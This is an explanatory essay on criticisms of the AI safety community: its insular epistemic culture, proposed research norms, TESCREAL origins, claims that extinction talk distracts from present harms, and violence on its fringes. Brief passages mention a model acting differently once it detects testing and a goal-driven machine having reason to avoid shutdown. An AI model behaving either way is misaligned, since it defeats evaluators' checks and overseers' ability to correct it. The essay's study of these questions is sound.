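Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, and four colleagues set out the first complaint in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its members recruit and fund one another and build on one another's work, then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. If that is right, a minister who consults a laboratory, a think tank and a professor may not be getting three independent opinions.

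The research began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to effective altruist causes until his company went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and her colleagues studied who did this kind of work and how the community kept itself going, looking at four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers that other members have posted.

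In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that much of this research appears on forums without peer review because members of the community think it is urgent. She found most of the people she interviewed earnest. The community was never completely closed. Not all of her interviewees were effective altruists, and she told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used Future Fund grants to take time off from teaching without looking into the ideas behind the money.

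LessWrong's rules can favour opinions already common there. Moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, and votes from users with a good record count for more. Both rules keep out careless posts, but they also give people who already fit in more say over what everyone else reads. Still, LessWrong has carried some of the best criticism of the institute, including Karnofsky's in 2012 and Barnett's in 2023.

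Every science has its own meetings, prizes and shared assumptions, so these alone are weak evidence against the community. A better test is whether outsiders can find mistakes and whether anyone acts on what they find. Open Philanthropy's critical review of the institute in 2016, and the reduced grant that followed, are fairly good evidence of both, although the foundation itself grew out of effective altruism.

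Peer review has also become much more common since then. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290. Many people who work on AI safety have no connection with the Rationalists. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an ordinary engineering problem. Their review left out forum posts, so it offers little evidence about the community that Ahmed and her colleagues studied.

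The complaint about money is harder to answer. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) welcomed meetings between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, but felt that the safety side dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about extinction escaped some of academia's bad habits but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

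### Stricter rules for research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes rules that would make the field easier for outsiders to check. Most AI research tries to show what a system can do. Safety research has to show what a system will not do, which takes far more evidence. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 uses. The chance that it passes 1,000 independent tests without a single failure is

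0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. A clean result therefore means little unless readers know how hard the researchers looked, and even less if the model can tell that it is being tested.

Navaie tried out a checklist on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main result. If one alignment paper in five had such a check, a random sample of ten would contain none about 11 per cent of the time. If half did, that would happen only about once in 1,000 samples. The pilot is decent evidence that outside checking is uncommon. It had no comparison group, so it does not show that alignment is worse than other AI research, and Navaie did all the scoring alone.

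The proposed remedy is a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of remaining uncertainties. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research against it. A four-level scale would set how much researchers must disclose when full publication might reveal a dangerous method or a company's secrets. A separate procedure would settle disputes about dangerous information. Other rules are meant to stop people from gaming the scores.

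Raters who applied the code to eight existing papers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but nobody has yet shown that it makes research more reliable. A laboratory that adopted it alone would also take on burdens that its rivals avoided, which Navaie recognises as a coordination problem. The code would only partly answer Ahmed and her colleagues, because independent checks could catch errors in a paper about deceptive models but would not change the community's choice to study such models.

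### Where the ideas came from

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the community's intellectual origins. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence grew out of seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now). They coined the term TESCREAL from the movements' initials while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the news site Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

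Their historical argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century ranked people by supposed quality, especially intelligence, and wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. The biologist Julian Huxley, who later headed Britain's Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.
3. The Extropians revived transhumanism around new technology in the late twentieth century, and the later movements drew on many of the same people and beliefs.
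4. These movements still hope for beings of superior intelligence, and they now expect to get them by building AI.

In this view, the people racing to build a superintelligence and the people warning against it belong to one movement, and both groups believe that superintelligence will bring either paradise or extinction. Torres, who spent ten years in these circles, told Hendrix that the profit motive may be less than half of the reason the leading AI companies exist.

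The later links in this chain are solid. Yudkowsky announced his plan for the Singularity on the Extropians' mailing list, and DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through him. The link to eugenics is weaker. Governments forcibly sterilised people in the name of eugenics, while transhumanists mostly want individuals to choose their own enhancements. Some of Yudkowsky's main ideas also conflict with eugenics. He treats the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein as trivial, and his coherent extrapolated volition was to include every living person. But Gebru and Torres can point to a continuing interest in breeding for intelligence. Ahmed notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers selecting embryos for particular traits.

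In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan describes TESCREAL as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. The label does identify a real network of people, but it is less useful for predicting what they think, since it covers both people who want to build a superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want a worldwide ban.

Even a fully accurate account of where the community's ideas came from would not show that its warning about AI is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which works just as well for researchers who now use it to test algorithms for racial bias. Similarly, anyone can check whether a machine with a long-term goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, regardless of who first said so.

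The origins of a belief matter more when other people have to take it on trust. A researcher who says that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is reporting a judgement that nobody else can fully inspect. If ten such researchers formed their views from the same books and forums, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their views independently.

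In the autumn of 2026, the journalist Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo, which he founded, that the popular versions of effective altruism, Rationalism and longtermism were a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. It gave him pause that so many of the people predicting doom held them. But he also warned that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", using ERL as an abbreviation for the three movements. In a later article there, he found it bizarre that an industry should call AI inevitable while saying that it might soon exterminate everyone, and observed that members of these movements were everywhere among both the people building AI and those alarmed by it.

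Marshall says he lacks the background to judge the technical arguments, and his doubt is reasonable for someone in that position. But it should count against the movement's members, not against people such as Hinton, who came to share their fear for his own reasons.

### What the ancestry can still show

Silva argues that AI safety treats a harm as catastrophic only if it threatens humanity as a whole, and so overlooks harm to Black people. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm that affects society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

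Some of this gap comes from the method. The classifier saw only titles and abstracts, and had to put each paper in exactly one category. Silva defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks of highly capable systems. A paper about racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics.

The AI companies' safety policies are better evidence. Most have a threshold for biological weapons but no threshold that requires the company to act if a model discriminates against Black users in housing or policing. Silva names two exceptions, the policies of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. The gap is real, but eugenics is not needed to explain it. Companies may have left discrimination to other teams, or found it harder to express as a threshold.

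The movement's ancestry would matter a great deal if the dispute about extinction came down to the movement's values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested something close to this by using several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, 209 of them about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more when guests argued about friendships with chatbots.

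That counts against the view that belief in the danger is mainly an expression of ideology. The evidence is limited, though, because speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated and the models had to infer them. A study of what guests say about extinction also cannot show whether extinction deserved so much of the conversation, which is what many critics dispute.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harm

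In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, Frederike Kaltheuner of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, and Gebru argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turned their case into a formal argument. Its premises are that talk of extinction has four effects, listed in the table, and that these effects distract from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

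| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues | What the reply leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear | Whether the warnings also attracted some founders and investors |
| Executives dominate debates about policy and argue for self-regulation | Executives have this influence in many industries, and usually play risks down | Whether the warnings won them extra access |
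| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies do respond to present scandals | What companies say to officials in private |
| Politicians write laws about future systems | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | How much time legislators spent on the vetoed bill |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs may exist. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Their reasoning can still be checked, but its weak point is that evidence for a cause is often missing because little research has been done. President Biden's executive order on AI shows the difficulty. Swoboda and colleagues cite it because it dealt with bias, fraud and jobs. Ahmed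 cites it because, in her view, its attention to biological weapons used up energy that could have gone into more practical rules. Both descriptions can be true, and nobody knows what the order would have contained if officials had never heard of existential risk.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best direct test of whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no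 less worried about present harm. In every case, people worried much more about present harm than about extinction.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which a frightened reader forgets about bias, but weak evidence about legislators and funders. A survey participant can be very worried about everything, while a committee with time for six hearings has to choose six subjects, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of lobbying. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. If that figure is right, the spending could affect what Congress works on without changing anyone's answers to a survey.

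A proper test would compare the numbers of hearings, bills and grants before and after the warnings of 2023. For research, the conference papers allow a rough comparison. By Silva's figures, the two main conferences on AI ethics accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025. All ten conferences together nearly tripled in size over the same years, so these two kept pace with the field, though safety research grew far faster. The figures don't show whether ethics research would have grown faster if some of the people and money had not gone to safety.

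The critics and the early Rationalists also agree on more than either side usually admits. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue in which Gebru and Torres published their paper, would like engineers to build AI for specific jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, because narrow systems are easier to understand and control. The institute is campaigning for a halt to progress towards superintelligence that would still allow much the same kind of AI.

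### Violence on the edges of the movement

Some critics blame the movement's language for violence. The worst case involves the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who belonged to the Rationalist scene in the San Francisco Bay Area before turning against it. In November 2019 police arrested Ziz and three others during a protest at a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. In 2025 the Associated Press connected the group to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. The dead were a landlord, the parents of one member, a US Border Patrol agent and two of the group's own associates.

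No published account suggests that the killers chose a victim in order to stop AI. The dispute with the landlord began over rent, and the agent died in a shoot-out after a traffic stop. The Zizians are therefore better evidence about the community than about whether its warning about AI is right. A movement that tells young people that the fate of the world may depend on following an argument wherever it leads will probably attract a few who reach terrible conclusions. Its leaders have good reason to watch for isolated groups forming around one person, but a handful of people who had broken with the movement cannot show how common the problem is within it.

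The attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 have a closer connection to the fear of AI. According to Shapira, who hosted a podcast debate that week about who was to blame, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house, and in a separate incident someone fired a gun at or near it. The person accused of throwing the Molotov cocktail had joined PauseAI's online chat and posted about 30 messages, some of which hinted at taking matters into their own hands. Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI and so has an interest in defending it, says other members told the person clearly that the group did not do that.

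PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. People working on AI safety also condemned the attack, while some opponents of AI from outside the field celebrated it.

Shapira's opponent, the short seller Steven Balik, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" for writing in Time about airstrikes. Shapira rightly replied that the airstrikes were meant to enforce a treaty, but a person can take encouragement from an article without reading it carefully. Balik also blamed the AI companies, whose talk of godlike machines confuses and frightens the public, and he thought they should explain plainly what good their products do.

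The movement's own argument does not support such attacks. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, then hurting the head of one company achieves nothing, because other companies would carry on. Violence also makes governments less likely to listen to the people asking for a treaty.

A false prediction of disaster can inspire violence as easily as a correct one, so the attacks are not evidence for or against the warning. They do matter for deciding how to deliver a warning that millions of people will hear, a few of whom are dangerous. Transformer argues that the attack may have been foreseeable, because a small technical community had warned of the danger before it built a broad movement that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.
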